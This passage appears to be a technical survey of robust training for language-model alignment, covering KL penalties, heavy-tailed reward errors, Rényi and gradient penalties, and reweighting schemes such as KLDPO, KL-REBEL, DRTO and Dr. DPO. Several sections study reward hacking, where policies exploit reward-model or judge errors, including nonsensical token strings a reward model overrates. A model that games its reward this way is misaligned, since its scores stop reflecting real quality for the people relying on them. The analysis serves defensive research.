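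Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for acting randomly and has no reference policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that policies trained this way are robust to certain changes in the reward and, when the training reward is suitably altered, to certain changes in the transitions. In one simulation, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole that an adversarial search had moved. When the hole was moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, having learned several routes to the hole.

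Their test of changed rewards is less informative because it mostly confirms that maximum-entropy training does well on its own objective. On four standard control tasks, only maximum-entropy training did well under the worst-case reward, r − log π, but the average of that reward is exactly what maximum-entropy training maximises.

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, work in the other direction, starting from a set of possible rewards and deriving the regulariser that protects against that uncertainty. They show that a penalty on the policy covers only uncertain rewards. Uncertain transitions require a further term that depends on the values of the states.

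*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) brings these results together and derives the constraint E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] ≤ 1. For the KL penalty, the approach of Derman and colleagues limits each action's subtraction separately, to β log(π/π_ref). The constraint from Brekelmans and colleagues allows a larger set of subtractions, because the adversary can subtract more from one action if it subtracts less from another.

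Brekelmans and colleagues also correct two conclusions that Eysenbach and Levine had drawn. An entropy bonus replaces the average in the constraint with a sum, Σ exp(Δr/β) ≤ 1. No Δr can then be positive, so the adversary can only raise rewards, and even leaving them all unchanged breaks the constraint. In the two-action example, an entropy bonus produces the same policy as the KL penalty, but both modified rewards are 1.31, which is higher than either action's true reward. This guarantee doesn't protect against a reward model that scores responses too high. Eysenbach and Levine had also inferred from this constraint that stronger regularisation may make a policy less robust, but it makes the policy more robust when the constraint includes the reference policy again.

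To illustrate the theory, Brekelmans and colleagues trained policies in a grid world with a reward of 5 at a goal and −1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the reward for moving toward the water. A stronger penalty produced more random policies, which could withstand larger changes in reward but had a lower penalised value. The experiments confirmed that the adversary makes all actions equally good, but they did not test the policies against reward errors from any other source.

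For language models, the choice of reference policy matters a great deal. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a policy that picks every token with equal probability, which writes gibberish. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compares the two penalties on a summarisation task, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, every model with an entropy bonus over-optimised, whatever the size of the bonus. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model trained stably but did about as well with no bonus, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed to beat its starting point. Each setting was run only once. The bonus was also divided by response length, so the experiment matches the theory only approximately.

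### Which reward errors the penalty covers

The constraint E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] ≤ 1 uses no evidence about the reward model. The adversary can subtract at most β log(1/p) from the reward of a response with reference probability p. At β = 0.1, this limit is 0.07 for a response with probability one half, and 10 for a response with probability e^(−100), which is not unusual for a paragraph of text. For a given β, the limit depends only on p, so an unusually good answer and a string that exploits the reward model get the same limit if the reference policy is equally unlikely to produce them.

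Many realistic errors lie outside the set because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of Δr under the reference policy cannot be above zero. Suppose a reward model overrates answers in list format and is right about all others. Correcting this error means subtracting a positive amount from the rewards of lists and nothing from the rest, which would make the average positive.

A shift by a constant brings such an error back into the set, and it does not affect how the reward ranks responses. This leads to a more useful guarantee. Write η(y) for the reward model's error, meaning its score minus the true reward. For every policy π and every b > 0,

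E_π[η] − E_ref[η] ≤ bD(π‖π_ref) + b log E_ref[exp((η − E_ref[η])/b)].

The left side is the part of the policy's apparent improvement that is not real. If the error is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation s, the right side becomes s√(2D) at the best choice of b, where D is the policy's divergence. The worst-case mean over a KL ball of radius D increases by the same amount, but here the policy does the reweighting.

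For example, if s = 0.5 and the divergence is 10 nats, the illusory part of the improvement is at most 2.24. If the proxy score has risen by 3, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.76.

The training coefficient β does not appear in this bound. The penalty helps only by keeping D small, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty amounted to stopping training early. The bound also depends on the whole distribution of errors under the reference policy, including its upper tail. A sample of 10,000 responses is enough to estimate s well, but it provides almost no information about errors that occur once in a million responses, and training may move the policy toward the responses with those errors.

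### Using the penalty with pessimistic scores

The KL penalty does not depend on disagreement between reward models, whereas the pessimistic effective reward of Hahami and colleagues does. In the earlier example, response A has a mean score of 0.6, but two of the ten reward models disagree with the other eight, while all ten score response B at 0.5. Suppose the reference policy produces only these two responses, equally often, and β = 1.

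With the penalty alone, the policy writes A 52% of the time. The adversary subtracts 0.05 from A and adds 0.05 to B only because A has the higher mean. It would do the same if all ten models had scored A at 0.6.

Using pessimistic scores at τ = 1 as well introduces a second adversary, which reweights the reward models. It lowers A's score by 0.42, to 0.18, and cannot change B's, so the policy's preference switches from A to B, and it writes B 58% of the time. The KL penalty's adversary limits how strongly the policy acts on that preference. It responds to this policy by adding 0.17 to A's score and subtracting 0.15 from B's, which leaves both at 0.35.

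Pessimism over scores cannot detect errors that all the reward models share, but the bound s√(2D) includes them because η is the total error. However, a KL penalty restrains every change to the policy, good or bad. These differences may explain why combining the two methods worked well for Coste and colleagues, who needed a much smaller β with a pessimistic ensemble than with a single reward model.

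### Heavy-tailed errors

If the error's exponential average is infinite for every b, the bound on illusory improvement is infinite too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the reward as true utility plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Hu and Hong's tail condition fails here, with the policy in the adversary's place.

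Suppose the reward error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, so that errors above a million have probability 10^(−18). A policy that produces a response with such an error once in every 100,000 attempts, and otherwise matches the reference policy, has an average reward at least 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003 nats. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves average utility almost unchanged, so nearly all of the gain in reward is error.

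A KL penalty protects against reward errors that are light-tailed and independent of utility. The best policy reweights responses by exp(r/β). Since r is utility plus error, this weight is the product of exp(utility/β) and exp(error/β). The second factor does not change the distribution of utility, because the error is independent of it. The policy therefore has the same average utility as one trained on true utility at the same β, although it moves further from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β goes to zero.

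Both conditions matter. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but its size depends on utility. They state that the average utility of responses whose reward exceeds a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because among responses with large errors, those with higher utility are more likely to exceed the threshold. The example still shows that independence matters, since with independent errors of this kind the average would rise without limit.

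The theorem proves that a catastrophic policy exists, but not that training would find it. Reinforcement learning reinforces only responses that the policy has sampled, and a response with a probability of 10^(−18) would almost certainly never be sampled. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together. They expect more trouble when developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its reward with the least added divergence by making rare exploits more extreme.

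Capping the reward rules out the catastrophe but can introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### The tails of real reward models

A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so no reward model's scores are strictly heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with Starling. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

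Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the Llama model's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would gain only 0.02 points of average reward, while its KL divergence from the Llama model would be about 13 nats. The exploit in the theorem instead gains a large reward with little KL divergence.

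The evidence for light tails comes from only two reward models, and there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, too many to search fully. If other reward models also have light tails, heavy tails do not explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is instead dependence between error and utility, because a policy that seeks out large errors may also pick up features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

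### Replacing the penalty

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large probability ratios. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]. For the policy that writes a response once in 100,000 attempts when its probability under the reference policy is 10^(−18), this divergence is about 18 nats, compared with 0.0003 for the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The best policy then reweights responses by a power of the amount by which their reward exceeds some threshold, instead of by the exponential of the reward.

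One experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and made the reward heavy-tailed by raising the proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, the policy's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off.

In a second experiment, the policy learned to produce nonsensical token sequences that a reward model overrates, so the heavy tail came from the reward model's weaknesses. The results followed the same pattern. However, every run used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. The Rényi penalty was therefore stronger as well as different, and some of the benefit may have come from keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

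*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes penalising large gradients instead of limiting how far the policy moves. This steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters make little difference to the objective. The paper derives a link between flatness and the accuracy of the reward model, and finds that the two also correlate in RLHF runs. The method beat a KL penalty on GPT-judged win rates, and on mathematics tasks it kept the policy from exploiting a language-model judge. Periodically resetting the reference policy during training improved the KL penalty's results, and those runs reached flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. Each reset also lets the policy move further from the original model, so a small total divergence cannot be the only source of protection.

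## Reweighting preference data toward high losses

Pessimistic scoring and the KL penalty both take the preference data as given. But the people who compared the responses may want different things from the people who later use the model. If most annotators prefer one style of answer, DPO teaches the model that style, even if most users prefer another. Xu and colleagues guard against this with KLDPO, which trains the policy on the mix of preference pairs that gives the highest loss within a KL ball around the original data.

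### One step of KLDPO

A training example is a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. The nominal distribution P is a joint distribution over all of these, so the adversary can make some prompts or judgements more common. In practice P is the dataset, and the adversary can only reweight examples already in it.

Each step follows the general training loop with a fixed τ. Each pair has the DPO loss ℓ = −log σ(m), where the margin m is the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. Pair i gets a weight proportional to exp((ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/τ), where ℓ̄ is the mean loss.

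Subtracting the mean has no effect, because it multiplies every weight by the same constant, exp(−ℓ̄/τ), which cancels when the weights are normalised to sum to one. Xu and colleagues nevertheless collect the losses from all their processors to compute ℓ̄ over the full batch. Collecting them helps only if the weights are also normalised over the full batch.

Ordinary DPO already gives more weight to badly fitted pairs, because the gradient of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is proportional to σ(−m). This gradient is 7.4 times as large for a pair with a margin of −2 as for one with a margin of 2. The two losses differ by exactly 2, so at τ = 1 KLDPO multiplies this ratio by another 7.4, to 55.

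### The effect on the learned policy

Suppose a share q of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, and the policy is flexible enough to fit every comparison. Ordinary DPO then sets the margin between y₁ and y₂ to log(q/(1 − q)). KLDPO with a fixed τ minimises the average of exp(ℓ/τ), and this comparison contributes

q σ(m)^(−1/τ) + (1 − q) σ(−m)^(−1/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = [τ/(1 + τ)] log(q/(1 − q)).

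If 90% of annotators agree, the margin is 2.20 with DPO, 1.10 with KLDPO at τ = 1, and 0.20 at τ = 0.1. For a given τ, every margin shrinks by the same factor, so KLDPO learns the same policy as DPO with β(1 + 1/τ) in place of β. For example, KLDPO with β = 0.01 and τ = 0.1 is equivalent to DPO with β = 0.11. Shrinking the margins is a sensible hedge, since a policy that might face users with other tastes should move less toward the annotators' tastes, but raising β in DPO has the same effect.

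The equivalence is exact only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can fit all of them. A real network can't reduce every loss independently, because its parameters affect many pairs at once, so the weights influence which pairs it fits. KLDPO can therefore learn a policy that DPO would not learn at any β. A fair test would still compare KLDPO with DPO at several values of β. Xu and colleagues used the same β for every method, 0.1 in their emotion experiment and 0.01 in their Llama experiments.

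### The error bound

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's parameters θₙ, fitted to n pairs, lie from the parameters θ* that KLDPO would find with unlimited data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θₙ − θ*‖² ≤ [τ_max/(γκ)] √(8 exp(L/τ_min) log(2/δ)/n).

Here L is the largest possible loss, τ_min and τ_max are limits on the adversary's best temperature, and γ measures the curvature of the DPO loss and is at most β²/4. The error itself therefore shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. Ordinary DPO's error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so it needs only four times as many.

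The proof assumes that the policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of each response's probability is a weighted sum of known features plus a constant for the prompt. It also assumes that the losses are bounded and that the best temperature stays between τ_min and τ_max. Finally, it assumes that the pairs vary by at least κ in every direction of the feature space under every distribution in the KL ball. This last assumption is strong because the adversary may concentrate weight on a few similar pairs.

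The exponential constant makes the bound useless at low temperatures. Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, so if τ_min were 0.005, the lowest temperature in the experiments, exp(L/τ_min) would be at least 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. (The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the square of the range, to exp(ℓ/τ), so the exponent should probably be 2L/τ_min.) The bound also covers only how well n pairs determine the robust policy, not how well that policy works for a different group of users.

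Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in the proof. It shows that the sample loss is close to the true loss for any fixed parameters, then applies this to θₙ, which depends on the sample. A valid proof has to cover all possible parameters at once, which makes the bound depend on the number of features, d. Sahu and Wells give such a proof for a related method, described below, with a faster rate of n^(−1/2) up to logarithms. They expect the same rate for KLDPO, so the n^(−1/4) rate probably comes from the proof technique.

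### Tests with shifted preferences

The most controlled of Xu and colleagues' experiments used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue short texts. A classifier scored each continuation for anger and fear, and simulated annotators chose between continuations using a mixture of the two scores, weighted 0.1 for anger and 0.9 for fear. The evaluation then gradually moved the weight from fear to anger. Under this shift, DPO's reward fell steeply, while KLDPO's stayed roughly level and was higher than DPO's.

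A KL ball can represent this change. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so even when one continuation is pure fear and the other pure anger, the simulated annotators choose fear only 69% of the time in training. If they cared only about anger, they would choose fear 27% of the time. The divergence between these two label distributions is 0.37 nats, and it is smaller for every other pair of continuations. One would also expect a flat curve from a policy that had moved less far from its starting point, so a comparison with DPO at a higher β matters.

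The second experiment used a Llama model with one billion parameters and ArmoRM, a reward model that rates 19 qualities of a response separately. Xu and colleagues chose two qualities at a time, such as truthfulness and complexity, and labelled pairs of responses by the average of the two ratings. They evaluated the policies on five scores, three of which were not used for the training labels. For each of the three pairs of qualities, KLDPO beat DPO on all five scores. ArmoRM provided both the training labels and the evaluation, so a response that exploits a weakness of ArmoRM could do well on both. One reward model's ratings may also be more alike than the preferences of different groups of people.

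### The leaderboard results

In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and paired the one that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They then tested the trained models on six public benchmarks. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
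| MATH (competition problems) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| MUSR (reasoning about short stories) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The gains on IFEval and MATH are large, but so is the loss on MUSR, almost all of which comes from two of its three subtasks. In one, which requires the model to work out where people think an object is, accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.26. The 3-billion-parameter model made similar gains, from 0.55 to 0.74 on IFEval and from 0.08 to 0.19 on MATH, and lost no more than 0.01 on MUSR. The smallest model's score changed much only on IFEval, where it rose from 0.48 to between 0.53 and 0.56.

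The comparison omits the models' scores before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether KLDPO improved the 8-billion-parameter model or just damaged it less than DPO did. The second seems more likely for MATH, where this model scored 0.03 after DPO, while the model an eighth of its size scored 0.07 or 0.08 after the same kind of training. Two more passes through the data also lowered the larger model's IFEval score under DPO from 0.62 to 0.53. But shorter training does not reproduce KLDPO's gain on the smallest model, whose IFEval score under DPO was 0.48 after two, four and six passes.

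These benchmarks measure how well a model keeps its general skills after preference training. They don't measure a shift in preferences, which means that people rank the same two responses differently, because the correct answer to a competition problem doesn't depend on who asks. A direct test would be to train a model on one group's comparisons and have another group judge its answers.

### Regression to relative rewards

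KLDPO works with a fixed dataset, which soon stops resembling the policy's own output. Sahu and Wells apply the same weights to REBEL, a method that collects new data in every round. REBEL samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t, scores them with a reward model, and fits the next policy by minimising

( β log[π(y₁|x)/π_t(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_t(y₂|x)] − [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] )².

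The first two terms have the same form as the margin in DPO, except that π_t replaces the reference policy and Sahu and Wells write 1/η for β. The squared loss fits this margin to the size of the reward gap, whereas DPO uses only which response won. KL-REBEL computes this loss for each pair, weights the pairs in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ) with a fixed τ, and takes several gradient steps before sampling again.

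At the start of a round, the new policy equals π_t and the loss is the squared reward gap, so the first step gives the most weight to the pairs with the widest gaps. At τ = 4, a pair with a gap of 3 gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 1. If the reward model badly overrates one response, the gap is likely to be wide, and KL-REBEL will put extra weight on fitting the error. Squaring the gaps also gives the losses heavier tails. For normally distributed gaps with standard deviation s, the average of exp(ℓ/τ) is infinite at the start of a round unless τ is above 2s².

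Sahu and Wells conclude from their faster rate that robustness has no statistical penalty. This is true of how their bounds depend on n, but the bound for the KL version still contains the exponential of the largest possible loss divided by τ_min. Their emotion runs used β = 100, and if the size of the parameters is at most 1, the theorem's limit on a single loss is above 640,000.

In the emotion experiment, KL-REBEL kept more of its reward under the shift than REBEL or KLDPO, and a version with a chi-squared ball was the most stable. In another test, Llama models trained on pairs scored by ArmoRM were evaluated on Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the percentage of those comparisons for which training raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

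| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| KL-REBEL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL with a chi-squared ball | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The KL adversary adds 2.0 to 2.6 points in each case, with a stated uncertainty of 1.1 to 1.6 points on each figure. This is better evidence about preference shift than the leaderboard, because the labels come from people outside the training data. But the test only compares probabilities of existing responses, so no one judged what the models write.

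### Reweighting parts of a response

A long answer to a maths problem may contain one bad step among many good ones, so *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (DRTO) reweights parts of responses. It builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which runs PPO with per-token rewards from a model trained with DPO. DRTO divides each response into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, cutting where the model gave its chosen token a probability below 5%. The nominal distribution P gives every response in the batch the same total weight and splits that weight equally among the response's spans.

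Unlike KLDPO and KL-REBEL, DRTO fixes the radius and solves for τ in every batch. Its radius of ρ = 0.01 lets the adversary raise the average loss by only about 0.14 standard deviations.

A high loss also has a different meaning in PPO, where it marks a span that turned out worse than expected. Before the policy changes, PPO's loss for a token is the negative of the token's advantage, which estimates how much better the token was than the policy's average choice. DRTO thus gives more weight to discouraging bad steps and less to reinforcing good ones.

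The maths experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 problems, and the coding experiments trained a Qwen model of the same size on 5,000 prompts. "Fine-tuned only" means supervised training on the same data, without reinforcement learning.

| Accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned only | RTO | DRTO with a KL ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 61.4 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
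| GSM8K in Spanish | 63.6 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| MATH-500 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| GPQA | 24.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 84.8 | 87.8 | 85.4 |
| MBPP (coding) | 69.4 | 60.6 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.5 | 37.8 | 40.5 |

The largest maths gain is on the benchmark closest to the training data, and the gain on MATH-500 is four questions. On coding, DRTO's scores are all within a point of the fine-tuned model's, so it mostly avoided the drop in scores that RTO caused on two of the benchmarks. Each result comes from one training run. In the maths runs, DRTO also used half RTO's initial KL penalty and collected twice as many responses before each round of updates, and either difference could account for part of the gain.

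Cutting responses into spans made little difference to the KL version. Reweighting whole responses gave 76.8% on GSM8K and 18.6% on MATH-500, close to the results with spans. A version with a chi-squared ball gained more from spans, rising from 18.6% to 22.4% on MATH-500.

### Weighting groups of prompts

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reweights groups of maths problems instead of single examples. For each prompt, the method tracks how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds. It uses this rate to group prompts by difficulty, so the groups change as the model improves. It keeps a running average L_b of the loss in each group b, and multiplies the advantages of the prompts in that group by a factor proportional to exp(L_b/τ), up to a cap.

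With B groups and a distribution q over them, the adversary's problem has a familiar solution:

max over q of { Σ q_b L_b + τH(q) } = τ log Σ exp(L_b/τ),

where H is the entropy. This is the entropic risk with equal nominal probability for every group, plus the constant τ log B. In theory, then, a rare type of problem starts with as much weight as a common one. The training rule works differently, because it multiplies the weights of prompts that arrive at their natural frequencies, so a group's influence still depends on its size.

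The main difference from a KL ball over single examples is that the adversary can't give different weights to prompts in the same group. Suppose one prompt has a loss of 5 because its answer key is wrong, while the others in its group have a loss of 1. At τ = 1, an adversary over single prompts would give the faulty prompt 55 times the weight of each of the others, whereas an adversary over groups weights them all equally. However, the group adversary doesn't protect against a shift toward one kind of problem within a group.

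The method builds on GRPO, whose standardised rewards provide some further protection. A prompt on which every attempt fails has zero advantages, so a large weight has no effect on them. However, the advantages for each prompt average zero, so by the paper's formulas the average loss in a group, before the policy moves, is just the KL penalty. If the code follows the formulas, the weights may depend more on how far the policy has moved from its starting point on a group than on how often it fails there.

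The experiments trained Qwen models on about 14,000 problems. The table shows the percentage of test questions for which at least one of eight answers was correct, averaged over several benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | Group weighting | More attempts for some groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

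The last column shows a separate method that doesn't change the weights but redistributes a fixed number of attempts among the groups. It does about as well, so adversarial weights are not the only way to get these gains. The results come from each run's best checkpoint, which may overstate how well all the methods perform. A smaller test on the MATH benchmark measured robustness more directly. Accuracy on the worst group of problems was 33.9% with GRPO and 39.6% with group weighting.

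### Mislabelled pairs

A pair can have a high loss because it represents a neglected group of users, because it is hard, or because someone clicked on the wrong response. Exponential weighting gives the pair more weight in all three cases. Swapping the label of a pair with margin m raises its loss from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m), an increase of exactly m. A mislabelled pair therefore gets exp(m/τ) times the weight of an otherwise identical pair with the correct label. If 10% of labels are wrong, the mislabelled pairs receive the following share of the total weight:

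| Margin on correctly labelled pairs | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 45% |
| 2 | 45% | 86% |
| 3 | 69% | 98% |

The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because its margins grow. The wrong labels then pull the margin back, and by the earlier formula it settles at 1.10 for τ = 1, half of what DPO reaches on the same data. The formula gives the same result whether the dissenting 10% of labels are mistakes or the sincere views of a minority. The smaller margin is the protection KLDPO is meant to provide if they are sincere views, but it reduces accuracy without any benefit if they are mistakes.

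The hazard is well known from other uses of distributionally robust training. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that such training performed poorly and was unstable on large real datasets in which the mix of subgroups shifts, and they identified sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause. Preference data seem especially prone to this problem. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that people are inconsistent and may judge the same pair differently at different times, so collecting more data is unlikely to remove the noise.

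Dr. DPO reverses the sign of the exponent, so pairs with high losses get less weight. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that a high loss can also come from a correctly labelled but difficult pair, and this approach would neglect such pairs.

An algorithm also cannot reliably separate the errors from the other labels when each pair has only one label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that identifying every flipped label among n such pairs requires margins of order log n. This is probably because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a sincere annotator still chooses the less favoured response with probability of about e^(−m) at a margin of m, so n pairs contain about n·e^(−m) sincere dissents. This number falls below one only when m exceeds log n. For 10,000 pairs, log n is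 9.2, a margin at which annotators would agree 99.99% of the time. Asking several people to judge the pairs with the highest losses would help, because repeated judgements can distinguish a slip from a real difference in taste.

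## Reweighting noisy preference data toward low losses

If some labels are wrong, one remedy is to reverse the sign of the exponent, so that the pairs the policy fits worst get the least weight instead of the most. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) does this with Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". Dr. DPO uses the same KL ball and duality as KLDPO, the method of Xu and colleagues that gives more weight to high-loss pairs, but it treats mislabelled pairs in the opposite way.

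### The loss and its weights

Wu and colleagues start from the log-likelihood of each label, log σ(m), where m is the DPO margin. This is −ℓ, the DPO loss with its sign reversed. They maximise its average over every reweighting Q of the data in a KL ball around P. With a price of τ per nat in place of a fixed radius (they write β′ for τ), the problem is to choose the Q that minimises

E_Q[ℓ] + τD(Q‖P).

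This has the same form as the earlier problem for rewards, with ℓ in place of r. The solution is therefore Q proportional to P exp(−ℓ/τ), and the minimum is

−τ log E_P[exp(−ℓ/τ)].

Dr. DPO trains the policy to minimise this quantity, which takes one more line of code than DPO. Since exp(−ℓ) = σ(m), each pair's weight is proportional to σ(m)^(1/τ), which at the default τ = 1 is the probability the policy gives to the label. As τ goes to infinity, the weights become equal and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

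### A best case over the ball

Dr. DPO uses the lowest average loss over the ball, although the paper describes it as optimising against worst-case scenarios, which would mean using the highest. The policy and the reweighting both minimise the same loss, so there is no adversary. By Jensen's inequality, the Dr. DPO loss is never above the mean loss, whereas KLDPO's is never below it.

In an example from the paper, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and the second pair is mislabelled. At τ = 0.1, nearly all the weight moves to the first pair, which raises the average log-likelihood from −0.55 to about −0.1. Wu and colleagues call these weights a worst-case distribution, although they raise the policy's score.

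The sign also matters for their main theorem. The proof bounds the average log-likelihood from above, which gives a lower bound on the loss under an ideal distribution with correct labels, although they present it as an upper bound. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore does not guarantee a low loss on correctly labelled data.

Optimising the best case can be sensible when some labels are wrong. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong, and let C be the distribution of the correctly labelled examples. No example is more than 1/(1 − ε) times as likely under C as under P, so D(C‖P) is at most log(1/(1 − ε)). This bound is 0.11 nats if 10% of labels are wrong and 0.51 nats if 40% are. A KL ball of this radius around P therefore contains C, and Dr. DPO assumes that C is close to the distribution in the ball that the policy fits best. Its purpose is to reduce the effect of errors in the existing data,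 whereas KLDPO is meant for users who differ from the annotators.

### One batch under three weightings

Take four preference pairs at τ = 1, where the policy fits three of them and the label of pair 4 is wrong.

| Pair | Margin | Loss | Plain DPO weight | High-loss weight (KLDPO) | Low-loss weight (Dr. DPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
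| 3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 4 (mislabelled) | −2 | 2.13 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Value of the objective | | | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| Pair 4's share of the total pull on the margins | | | 54% | 87% | 16% |

The last row multiplies each weight by σ(−m), which is how strongly the DPO loss pushes the margin up. If the preference in all four pairs depends on the same feature of the responses, pair 4 pushes the policy in the opposite direction from the other three. Plain DPO then moves the policy slightly in the wrong direction, KLDPO moves it strongly in the wrong direction, and Dr. DPO moves it in the right direction.

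Under Dr. DPO, the size of the loss gradient with respect to a pair's margin m is proportional to σ(m)^(1/τ) σ(−m). It is largest at m = log(1/τ), which is zero at τ = 1, and fades for pairs that the policy fits very well or very badly. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) states that Dr. DPO lacks this fading, which robust statisticians call the redescending property, and that only the paper's own loss, Hölder-DPO, has it. This seems to be a mistake, because the influence the paper derives for a flipped pair under Hölder-DPO contains the factor σ(m)^γ, where γ is a setting of the method, and Dr. DPO has the same factor with 1/τ in place of γ.

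Every margin is zero at the start of training, so the weights can't yet separate wrong labels from correct ones. They can do so only after the policy has learned from the correct majority and the wrong labels have higher losses. This works well when labels are flipped at random, because most similar pairs are still labelled correctly. If most annotators share a bias, however, the policy learns it and the reweighting then gives the biased labels more weight.

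### Sharper preferences

Low-loss weighting also changes what the policy learns from honest disagreement. Suppose a share q of the labels prefer y₁ to y₂ and the policy can fit every comparison. Dr. DPO then maximises

q σ(m)^(1/τ) + (1 − q) σ(−m)^(1/τ).

For τ above 1, the best margin is

m = [τ/(τ − 1)] log(q/(1 − q)),

which is larger than DPO's margin, log(q/(1 − q)). The policy is the one that DPO would learn with β(1 − 1/τ) in place of β. KLDPO, by comparison, acts like DPO with a larger β.

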